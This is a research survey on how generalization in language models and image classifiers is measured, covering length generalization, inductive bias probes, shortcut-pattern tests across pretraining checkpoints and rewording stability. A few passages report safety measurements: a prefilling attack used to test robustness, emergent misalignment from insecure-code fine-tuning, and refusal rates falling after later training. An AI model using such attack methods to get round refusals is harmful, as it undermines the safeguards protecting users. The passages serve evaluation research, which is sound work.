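CLUTRR also tests only a narrow form of the ability, because a model can find the answer by following a single path of relations. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) introduces a benchmark that often requires more, and reports that the best specialized neural models struggled with it.

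Symbolic generalization means applying what was learned from concrete cases to symbolically related ones. A model that can add 2 + 5x and 3 + 4x should be able to add A + Bx and C + Dx. Barman and colleagues built a test from 214 GSM8K problems, each paired with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and different numbers. The model has to write a general formula for the first problem and then apply it to the numbers in the second. This separates failures to find the right formula from mistakes in calculating with it.

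Barman and colleagues tested models on addition. Every model was nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths in its training data, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Occasional wrong digits would not explain this. If a model got each digit wrong 1 percent of the time, its accuracy would fall only from about 90 percent on ten-digit answers to 82 percent on twenty-digit ones. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range of lengths the models could add accurately, but none prevented the collapse.

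### Predicting length generalization

Adding longer numbers than those in the training data is an example of length generalization. Researchers have a formal way to predict on which tasks transformers will achieve it, using a small programming language called C-RASP. Its programs count how many earlier tokens meet some condition and compare the counts. Such a program can check whether a string has more a's than b's, but without information about positions it cannot check whether a string of a's has an even length.

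*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves, for an idealized form of training, that transformers generalize to longer inputs on every task that a C-RASP program can perform. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains why they are likely to fail on other tasks. They would need more parameters or larger weights as inputs grow longer, and training tends to find simpler solutions that work only for the lengths in the training data.

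Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, tested the prediction on 125 regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. They devised an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language. They then trained GPT-2-style models to track the machine's state on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models stayed almost perfect well beyond the training length on languages that C-RASP can express, and failed soon after that length on the others. The theory even separates two languages that look nearly the same, strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and strings made of "ab" and "aabb", and transformers differed sharply in how well they generalized on the two.

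For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on long strings, and their main results show the best of up to five successful runs. The failures are convincing because even the best run failed. The successes show what a transformer can learn, but not how often it does.

However, C-RASP describes tasks rather than trained models. It makes the same prediction for every transformer trained on a given language, so it can't distinguish between models with matched loss.

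Length generalization also depends on the software around a model. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning on short tasks, with and without a harness. The harness keeps the long input outside the prompt and lets the model write code that sends small pieces of it to fresh copies of the model, so each copy receives a short, familiar kind of input. The test tasks were 2 to 64 times longer than the training tasks. Without the harness, the model often scored higher in training but did much worse on the long tasks. With the harness, its score on the long tasks stayed close to its training score.

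Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. A model that reads all the text can learn a shortcut that relies on text outside the current subtask, while a model that sees each subtask in isolation can't. The shortcut fails when the outside text changes. On data from the training distribution, the statistical guarantees for the two models differ only by a constant factor, so a generalization bound would hardly distinguish them.

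### The inductive bias probe

All these tests require the experimenter to choose a task and score the answers. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a model to many small new datasets and examines how it extrapolates. A few examples never determine the outputs for other inputs, so any learner has to extrapolate in some way. If a model trained on Othello games has learned to represent the board, it should extrapolate according to the board position.

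The researchers postulate a world model, which assigns every input to a state. In Othello, the input is a sequence of moves and the state is the resulting position, so two sequences that lead to the same position share a state. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and draw 100 labelled inputs. They fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset and record the labels it predicts for other inputs. They do this for 100 such datasets, each with new random labels, and then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

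They compute two scores:

respecting state = share of same-state pairs that get the same label

distinguishing state = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same label

For example, suppose inputs 1 and 2 belong to state A and inputs 3 and 4 to state B. There are four ways to label the two states, and each dataset contains one other labelled input from each state. The table shows the labels that three imaginary learners would predict for inputs 1 to 4.

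| Labels of A and B | Ideal learner | Learner that puts input 2 in state B | Learner that ignores B's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Respecting state | 8/8 = 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/8 = 1 |
| Distinguishing state | 1 − 8/16 = 0.5 | 1 − 12/16 = 0.25 | 1 − 16/16 = 0 |

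Across the four datasets, the two same-state pairs give 8 comparisons and the four different-state pairs give 16. The ideal learner gets 0.5 for distinguishing states because the random labels of A and B are equal half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. They need both scores because a learner can respect states perfectly just by giving every input the same label, as the last learner does.

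### Results on lattices and Othello

In the lattice task, a marker on a short line of positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and its position is the state. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in this task and in Othello. All five predicted a legal move 100 percent of the time on the lattice and at least 99.2 percent of the time in Othello. The table gives the networks' rescaled scores on a five-position lattice and in Othello, along with those of a transformer without pretraining.

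| Model | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

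On the lattice, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's score for respecting states unchanged and lowered its score for distinguishing them.

The models seem to group positions partly by which moves are legal. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Pretraining would encourage this, because telling apart two boards with the same legal moves does not help predict which move is legal next.

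### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravity

For the experiment on orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated paths of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. The postulated state is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, the researchers labeled the small datasets with linear functions of the state instead of random labels, and they compared the model with an "oracle" that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

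They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. To find out which law the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

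force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the fault was not in the search.

### Whether the probe predicts performance on new tasks

A generalization measure should predict something beyond itself. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their Othello models on three new tasks, such as telling which player has more tiles on the board. They conclude that models with better probe scores learn new tasks better. As evidence, they give correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on the three tasks and the ratio

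respecting state / (1 − distinguishing state)

which is higher for better probe scores. But they report these correlations without their signs, and the scores in their tables give negative values of the same size. The models with higher ratios did worse on the new tasks.

One model strongly influences this result. The recurrent network without pretraining scored 0.99 for distinguishing states, which gives it a ratio of 22.8, while no other model exceeds about 4.5. It also did poorly on all three tasks. Taken separately, the score for respecting states correlates positively with accuracy (between about 0.5 and 0.8), and the score for distinguishing states correlates negatively (about −0.7). With only ten models, half of them without pretraining, neither correlation is reliable.

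The problem is clearest with the transformer. Pretraining raised its accuracy at judging which player had more tiles from 75 to 96 percent, but neither probe score improved. One possible reason is that the Othello probe used only 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of the same moves, while the new tasks used full games. The probe describes how models extrapolate from small datasets, but so far there is little evidence that it predicts how well they will learn a new task.

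### The choice of world model

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can test only a world model that someone has proposed. A low score shows that the tested model doesn't extrapolate according to that world model's states, but not what it does instead.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler orbital data and varied how many past positions the model could see. With two positions, a linear readout of the internal activations recovered the gravitational force almost exactly (R² of 0.999) and the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100, it recovered the shape better than the force. The models given 100 positions seem to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. They also predicted positions more accurately than the models that represented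 forces. A model can therefore fail a test for Newton's laws and still have learned a coherent description of its data.

The way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions may have contributed to the nonsensical formulas. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the published model and could only roughly recover the true coordinates from its token vectors (R² = 0.86). A model without an accurate map of positions can hardly compute distances, let alone forces. In a simpler task, using 128 intervals instead of 7,000 made the map much more accurate.

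This criticism applies more to the explanation than to the finding. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for forces and ellipses in the activations but did not run the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their improved models would extrapolate according to Newton's laws.

### Effects of the fine-tuning procedure

The probe's scores also depend on the fine-tuning procedure. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples per dataset from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's score for respecting states fell from 0.86 to 0.58, and its score for distinguishing them rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The transformer had the highest score for respecting states with 10 examples, but both Mamba models scored higher than it did with 500. Changing the number of training steps affected the scores less for most of the models.

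The training objective can also affect generalization. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models rewarded for their final answers through reinforcement learning generalized better to new combinations than models trained to imitate target answers through supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models tended to overfit combinations that were frequent in training.

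The probe's results inevitably depend somewhat on the procedure, since the probe measures how a model learns. This dependence also lets the probe detect differences that outputs don't reveal, such as the one between the two versions of the toy network with weights u and v. But a comparison between models is meaningful only if the same procedure is used for all of them, and its result may not hold for another procedure.

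### Small models and large ones

Most of these results come from small models trained on a single artificial task. In a limited test of larger models, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, then asked for the remaining force values. Most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again found wrong laws. However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and the experiment covered only five solar systems and only models from 2025.

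*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) provides better evidence on how small and large models compare. Li and Webb trained small transformers from scratch to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB. For example, after "fox cup fox, pen hat" the answer is "pen", and after "fox cup cup, pen hat" it is "hat". Earlier work had found that pretrained language models solve such tasks with attention heads that represent a token's role, A or B, regardless of which token fills it. Li and Webb found similar heads in their small models.

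To measure how far a model relies on such roles, they changed its activations at the third token, subtracting the average for one rule and adding the average for the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the other rule's answer. The flip rate depended strongly on how diverse the training data were. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it was only 5 percent for models that learned two rules, although they answered new prompts correctly, and 95 percent for models that learned ten.

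In another experiment, some tokens always appeared in the same role during training. When every token did, models still did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but the flip rate fell from 98 percent to nearly zero. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles, models with a small vocabulary failed, but models with a larger vocabulary still answered correctly. Accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts could not have shown which models had learned the rule.

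Removing features of the transformer that seemed important for such reasoning had little effect, and even a plain multilayer network developed the same signs of symbolic processing. But architecture mattered a great deal in the study by Mészáros and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, since ABA and ABB patterns do not require counting.

These findings partly answer the objection that small models are unrepresentative. A small model may fail to learn a general rule because its training data is narrow, whereas web text is far more diverse. Experimenters can check this by varying the diversity of the data before they blame the model's size or architecture. But Li and Webb's small models, which inferred the rule much as pretrained models do, applied it to the new tokens by a different mechanism. Experiments on small models may therefore show which conditions favour general rules,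 but not how a large model will behave on a particular prompt. That requires testing the large model itself, for instance with prompts on which a familiar pattern and the intended rule lead to different answers.

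## Tests that set a shallow pattern against the intended task

When an easy pattern in a prompt and the intended task lead to different answers, the model's answer shows which of them it followed. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built six tests of this kind and ran them on successive checkpoints of four open models.

### The six tests

One of the tests gives the model solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to count upwards:

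8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3, 68 − 60 = ?

A model that continues the count answers 4, while one that does the subtraction answers 8. In the experiments, the prompt contained 32 solved problems, so continuing the count gives 33.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Test item | Pattern answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Film reviews with the labels swapped | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
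| Repetitive answer | Equations that all have the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | Problems with the answers 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthy answer | Claims that are as true or false as they sound | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury | False | True |
| Intuitive answer | None | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
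| Multi-hop persona | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure, in the first person | Who is your doctor? | None fixed | That figure's doctor |

In the first five tests, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the pattern answer and the intended answer, and counted an item as correct if the intended answer had the higher one. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent, so a score near zero means the model prefers the pattern almost every time. Because the model does not write an answer, bad formatting cannot count as a failure. The persona test has no fixed wrong answer, so they sampled 200 answers to each of five questions.

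A model's probabilities don't always match what it would write. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) found that ranking statements by likelihood and asking the model directly give increasingly different results depending on model size and post-training. In *No Second Run* (2026), the order of several scoring methods on a programming benchmark changed from one checkpoint to another.

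The tests also don't all reward the same tendency. A model has to follow the examples rather than what it learned in pretraining to pass the flipped-answer test, but it has to ignore a regularity in the examples to pass the successive-answer test. A change that makes a model rely more on its prompt could therefore raise one score and lower the other.

A correct answer is not always evidence of reasoning, either. The bat-and-ball problem is famous, and the 200 variants in the test change the objects and prices but keep the structure. A model that has learned the formula from web pages would pass.

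### Sudden switches during pretraining

The four models were OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. Their developers have published the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. All four trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter implies, so undertraining can't explain the results. Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining, in which the text came in random order.

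On the arithmetic test, OLMo3-32B scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion, while its pretraining loss and ordinary benchmark scores were stable. The other tests showed similar switches, which Wen and colleagues call mode-hopping. In the persona test, OLMo3-32B recognized Hitler from the facts about 90 percent of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20 and 95 percent at neighbouring checkpoints.

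Larger models gave the intended answer more often when Wen and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of text, but they had no advantage at equal training compute. On a letter-counting version of the repetitive-answer test, OLMo3-7B stayed near 0 percent throughout pretraining. It also mostly gave the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

Fine-tuning results also varied between checkpoints. In one experiment, the models learned the distances from an unnamed city to known cities and then had to name the city. In another, training on the same insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

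The evidence for sudden switches comes mainly from OLMo3, which has hundreds of public checkpoints. Apertus has only a little over 40, as Wen and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper, so its scores could have changed gradually between checkpoints.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports instead that generalization is unstable early in pretraining and improves steadily once the model has memorized enough data. It mainly studied a different model, OLMoE, and evaluated it on downstream tasks. Both accounts could be right, since OLMo3's ordinary benchmark scores were also stable.

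### Could something else explain the switches?

Benchmark scores always fluctuate a little between checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. A drop of 81 points is far outside that range. Wen and colleagues also tested accuracy on ten ordinary datasets with the same scoring method, and it stayed stable. These datasets included sentiment and topic classification with the correct labels, so the model had not lost the ability to classify texts.

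Accuracy can exaggerate a small change. Suppose a model's probability for the intended answer falls from 0.55 to 0.45 on every item, and the pattern answer has the remaining probability. Accuracy then drops from 100 percent to zero, but the difference between the two probabilities changes only from 0.1 to −0.1. Wen and colleagues also plotted this difference and still found the switches.

The optimizer might also be bouncing between nearby weights that give different answers. To test this, they loaded a checkpoint with its optimizer state and trained it for one more step on random pretraining text. The probabilities hardly changed, even at a large learning rate. This rules out jitter from one step to the next, but not a slower drift between neighbouring checkpoints, which are about 20 billion tokens apart. That is thousands of steps, even at several million tokens per batch.

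Averaging the weights of several checkpoints should cancel some of that drift. Wen and colleagues merged five consecutive checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, which reduced the switching but did not end it. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (2026) reports that averaging improves performance consistently while the learning rate is stable, but much less once the rate is falling. Because merging reduced the switching, some of it may come from ordinary movement of the weights.

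They suggest that general mechanisms compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training. In their view, the text in each stretch of training helps determine which kind prevails. All the evidence is behavioural, since they did not identify the competing mechanisms inside the network.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* had already found that the loss on individual texts can suddenly rise or fall while the loss on the whole corpus falls smoothly. Wen and colleagues add that a whole class of prompts can switch together.

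### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

If the tests reveal a general tendency, they should help developers choose which checkpoint to train further. Wen and colleagues took two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one that did well on most of the tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion). They fine-tuned both on worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 percent and the later one 29.8 percent.

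They also trained both checkpoints on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tried prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53 percent for robustness, compared with 21 percent for the later one. It also did better on both tests than the final pretraining checkpoint, the checkpoint after the next training stage, and a few nearby checkpoints. Training beyond 4.5 trillion tokens improved performance only on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data.

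*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a similar split. With longer pretraining, the loss after fine-tuning kept falling on conversations like those in the fine-tuning data but levelled off or rose slightly on other conversations.

The selection result is promising but rests on a single pair of checkpoints, and a random choice would have picked the better one half the time. GPQA has only a few hundred questions and guessing gives 25 percent, so part of the 6.5-point gap could be luck. The robustness gap is much larger, but it also comes from a single pair.

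Comparisons of single checkpoints can mislead. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a training method appeared to add 2.93 points at one checkpoint, but its average effect over six checkpoints was −0.28.

Other ways to choose a checkpoint take less compute or are better established. Kang and colleagues compared held-out loss and Pass@N, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the diversity of a model's output as a guide to which checkpoint will benefit from reinforcement learning. The tournament for coverage is another option. A convincing comparison would apply all of these to the same checkpoints. Wen and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for the mathematics experiment, but the model's written reasoning quickly became too short, so they used supervised fine-tuning instead.

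A more basic problem is that the tests often rank checkpoints differently, even when they have the same design. On the flipped-answer test, the correlation across checkpoints between scores on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, was only 0.43. The correlation between scores on sentiment and topic classification was below 0.1. A checkpoint that resists the pattern in film reviews may therefore follow it when sorting questions by topic. The correlations were higher in larger models, and scores on reworded versions of the same dataset agreed closely.

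Wen and colleagues suggest that results on SST-2 and IMDB differ because IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more words, such as "happy" and "sad", that push the model towards the usual label. If so, the score depends on how strongly the text pushes towards that label as well as on the model. They could still find two checkpoints that were good or bad on most tests, but such checkpoints may be unusual.

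### Choosing data to steer behaviour

In a preliminary experiment, Wen and colleagues tried to control the switches. They used the original training run to find pretraining text that had moved OLMo3-32B towards the count or the arithmetic, then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on one of the two kinds. The model's behaviour settled in the direction they intended, while a model trained on random pretraining text kept switching.

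This is the best evidence that the training text causes the switches. It is also puzzling, because the text was in random order, so any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should have nearly the same composition. Either a few texts matter a lot, or the model is so close to switching that a small difference in the text is enough. Wen and colleagues tested only the arithmetic task and one starting checkpoint, so we don't know whether the same data would improve answers on the other tests.

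Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show more directly that the text a model sees last in pretraining can have effects that ordinary tests miss. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens and trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each. One copy trained on general web text, one on discussions of harmful requests and how to handle them, and each of the other four on a different single source. All six then had the same instruction training. Their scores on tests of instruction following, general ability and refusal of harmful requests differed by only about one point.

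Next, Lu and colleagues trained the copies on pairs of better and worse answers, which mostly concerned helpfulness. All of the copies became less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the refusal rate fell more for the web-text copy (32.2 points) than for the safety-text copy (24.0 points). Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers had a similar effect. Both copies learned the task about equally well (59.4 and 58.7 percent), but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in one and 6.1 in the other.

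Copies that trained on safety text and then on web text lost much more refusal than copies that trained on the same text in the opposite order. The benefit of the safety text also depended on the size of the last stretch of training. When that stretch equaled about 1 percent of earlier training, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal. At 0.1 percent it preserved 3.0 points, with large differences between runs, and at 0.01 percent it preserved about 0.5.

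The OLMo3 checkpoints that switched are also separated by about 1 percent of earlier training, so recent text could plausibly have had an effect there. However, Lu and colleagues filled the last stretch with a single kind of text, while OLMo3 continued training on the same random mixture. The safety-text copy also had a drawback, because it refused more harmless requests.

### Stability under rewording

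The tests by Wen and colleagues require someone to decide which answer a model should give. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't. The paper defines generalization as giving the same response when a request changes form but keeps its meaning. Its method, the Stability-Aware Generalization Objective (SAGO), compares a model's response to an original prompt with its responses to many variants of that prompt.

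One original prompt asks for the richest person in the world who didn't finish high school. The variants add polite or insulting phrases, insert spaces and punctuation, or change letters to capitals. Others change the length, down to "Richest high school dropout?", or turn the question into a command. SAGO then measures changes along four axes:

| Axis | What SAGO compares |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | The direction of the activation vectors at the end of the prompt, averaged over layers |
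| Generation consistency | The wording of the responses (BLEU) and their meaning (BERTScore) |
| Confidence | The log probability of the response and the average uncertainty about each token |
| Mirroring | Whether the response copies the prompt's tone, noise or length |

Each change is divided by a fixed number so that it lies between −1 and 1. A prompt's score is the root mean square of its changes. For example, if four variants change the BERTScore by 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is

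√((0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04) / 4) ≈ 0.12

Squaring gives large changes more weight, and a score of 0 means nothing changed. The model's score on each axis is the average over all prompts. Omar and colleagues treat values above 0.05 as meaningful instability.

They tested eleven models on 16 prompts from each of six datasets. The table shows three open models and three closed ones.

| Model | Change in wording | Change in meaning | Mirroring |
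|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.837 | 0.178 | 0.384 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.630 | 0.085 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.520 | 0.080 | 0.441 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 | 0.005 |

No model was stable on every axis. Gemini's responses varied least in wording, and GPT-5.4's varied least in meaning. The ranking also depended on the dataset. Gemini's responses were more stable in meaning than Claude's on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (0.103 against 0.154), but less stable on the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified (0.095 against 0.068). Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones from the same family.

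Some of this instability is harmless. Two correct answers can use different words, and Omar and colleagues added BERTScore because BLEU penalizes paraphrases. A longer answer to a longer question may be what the user wants. The score compares each response with a single baseline response, so it also counts any variation in a service's answers to the same prompt as instability.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises a similar objection to earlier work on rewording. It tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the reported sensitivity came from scoring by likelihood or from rigid answer matching. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied much less and the ranking of models was more consistent.

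*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how much a small change in the template alters the interactions between parts of the input that influence the model's output, rather than comparing the wording of answers. On 50 open models, this measure agreed well with the consistency of their outputs.

None of these refinements removes the main objection, that a model can be consistently wrong. A model that names the same wrong person in the same words however someone phrases the question gets a perfect score for generation consistency, while one that gives the right answer in different words gets a worse score. Omar and colleagues accept that good benchmark performance is also necessary, but their score doesn't include it.

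In OLMo3, scores on reworded versions of a dataset rose and fell together, so a checkpoint that followed the pattern on the original reviews usually followed it on the reworded ones too. Comparing its answers across the versions could have made it look stable even while it got nearly every item wrong.

### Measures or further benchmarks?

The tests by Wen and colleagues provide information that loss does not. Prompts like the arithmetic one are too rare in web text to affect the loss noticeably, and OLMo3-32B's arithmetic score fell to zero without any sign of it in the loss. Ordinary benchmarks missed the change because they seldom include questions where a shallow pattern leads to the wrong answer.

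A score on these prompts is by itself a benchmark result. It could serve as a generalization measure only if it predicted other behaviour, such as the GPQA score after fine-tuning, across many models or checkpoints and better than loss does. Two selected checkpoints are too few to show this, and the low correlations between datasets suggest that a single test will not be enough.

SAGO is closer in form to a measure, because it needs no correct answers and can use any prompts that people can reword. But Omar and colleagues did not test whether a stable model does better on new tasks. Their scores measure consistency, which users may value for its own sake.

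Either kind of score becomes uninformative if developers train for it. For example, Wen and colleagues' own data selection could improve the arithmetic score without making the model better at resisting other patterns. Researchers can also use the tests in a way that avoids some of these problems, by checking whether measures computed from activations or gradients predict the behaviour observed in the tests, as Wen and colleagues did with several candidates.

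## How measures were tested on collections of image classifiers

The largest tests of generalization measures used image classifiers, because researchers can train thousands of small ones and their generalization gaps are wide enough to measure. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues trained networks with many different settings, computed 40 measures for each network and checked whether the measures ranked the networks by their gaps. Later researchers kept this basic design but disagreed about how to score the results, and the choice of score affected which measures looked good.

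### A grid of trained networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters, settings that developers choose before training. These were the network's depth and width, the learning rate, the batch size, the optimizer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). Three values for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained a convolutional network with every combination on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With five repetitions and a further run on photographs of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total.

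The researchers stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss on the training images reached 0.01. If every network had trained for the same number of epochs, those that learned faster would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap. The researchers also avoided data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Networks trained with it generalize better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so any measure that reflects the training loss would have identified them. The final losses still varied slightly around 0.01, and even this variation had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap.

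### Kendall's tau and its averaged version

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. Then

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose we train four networks with two depths and two learning rates:

| Network | Depth | Learning rate | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
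| A | Deep | High | 1 | 2 |
| B | Deep | Low | 2 | 1 |
| C | Shallow | High | 3 | 4 |
| D | Shallow | Low | 4 | 3 |

The measure ranks A and B in the wrong order, and also C and D. It ranks the other four pairs correctly, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Tau is positive only because of the pairs that differ in depth, because the measure misranks every pair of networks with the same depth.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute tau within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. They average these values for each hyperparameter, then average the results across hyperparameters. In the example, tau is 1 for the pairs that differ only in depth (A and C, B and D) and −1 for the pairs that differ only in learning rate (A and B, C and D), so the averaged coefficient is 0.

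This can also happen with real networks. The researchers considered an artificial measure that depends on a network's depth and is otherwise random. On their collection it would have an overall tau of 0.362, nearly as high as that of the best norm-based measure, but an averaged coefficient of only 0.11.

### The conditional independence test

A correlation can also arise when a hyperparameter affects the measure and the gap separately. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) explains the test that Jiang and colleagues devised for this problem. We choose up to two hyperparameters and compare only networks with the same values for them. We then calculate how much knowing which network has the higher measure reduces our uncertainty about which has the larger gap, as a fraction from 0 to 1. The measure's score is the lowest fraction over all choices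 of hyperparameters. A measure based only on depth would score 0, because it has the same value for all networks of the same depth.

The test ignores direction, so the measure in the table, which is always wrong among networks of equal depth, gets the same score there as one that is always right. The test also leaves at least five hyperparameters free to vary, and any of them could affect both the measure and generalization. Jiang and colleagues describe even their averaged coefficient as only a small step towards establishing causes.

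### Which measures did well

The table shows some of the measures tested on CIFAR-10. A positive value means that networks with a higher measure tend to have a larger gap, as the theory behind most of these measures predicts.

| Measure | Overall tau | Averaged coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
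| Overall size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Variation of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The true gap with random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The best measure was a form of sharpness. It measures how far the weights can move in the worst direction, in proportion to their size, before the training error reaches 10 percent. The last row is a baseline, for which the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to the true gaps. Sharpness did slightly better than this baseline by the averaged coefficient, but much worse by overall tau.

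Norm-based measures, which summarize the size of the weights, mostly did badly. The spectral bound is based on the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The theoretical upper limit on the gap rises with this product, but the actual gaps tended to fall as it rose. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the limit is far above the gaps. It happened partly because more dropout usually made the gap smaller and the norms larger. The spectral bound still had one of the higher scores on the conditional test, which gives a reversed ranking as much credit as a correct one.

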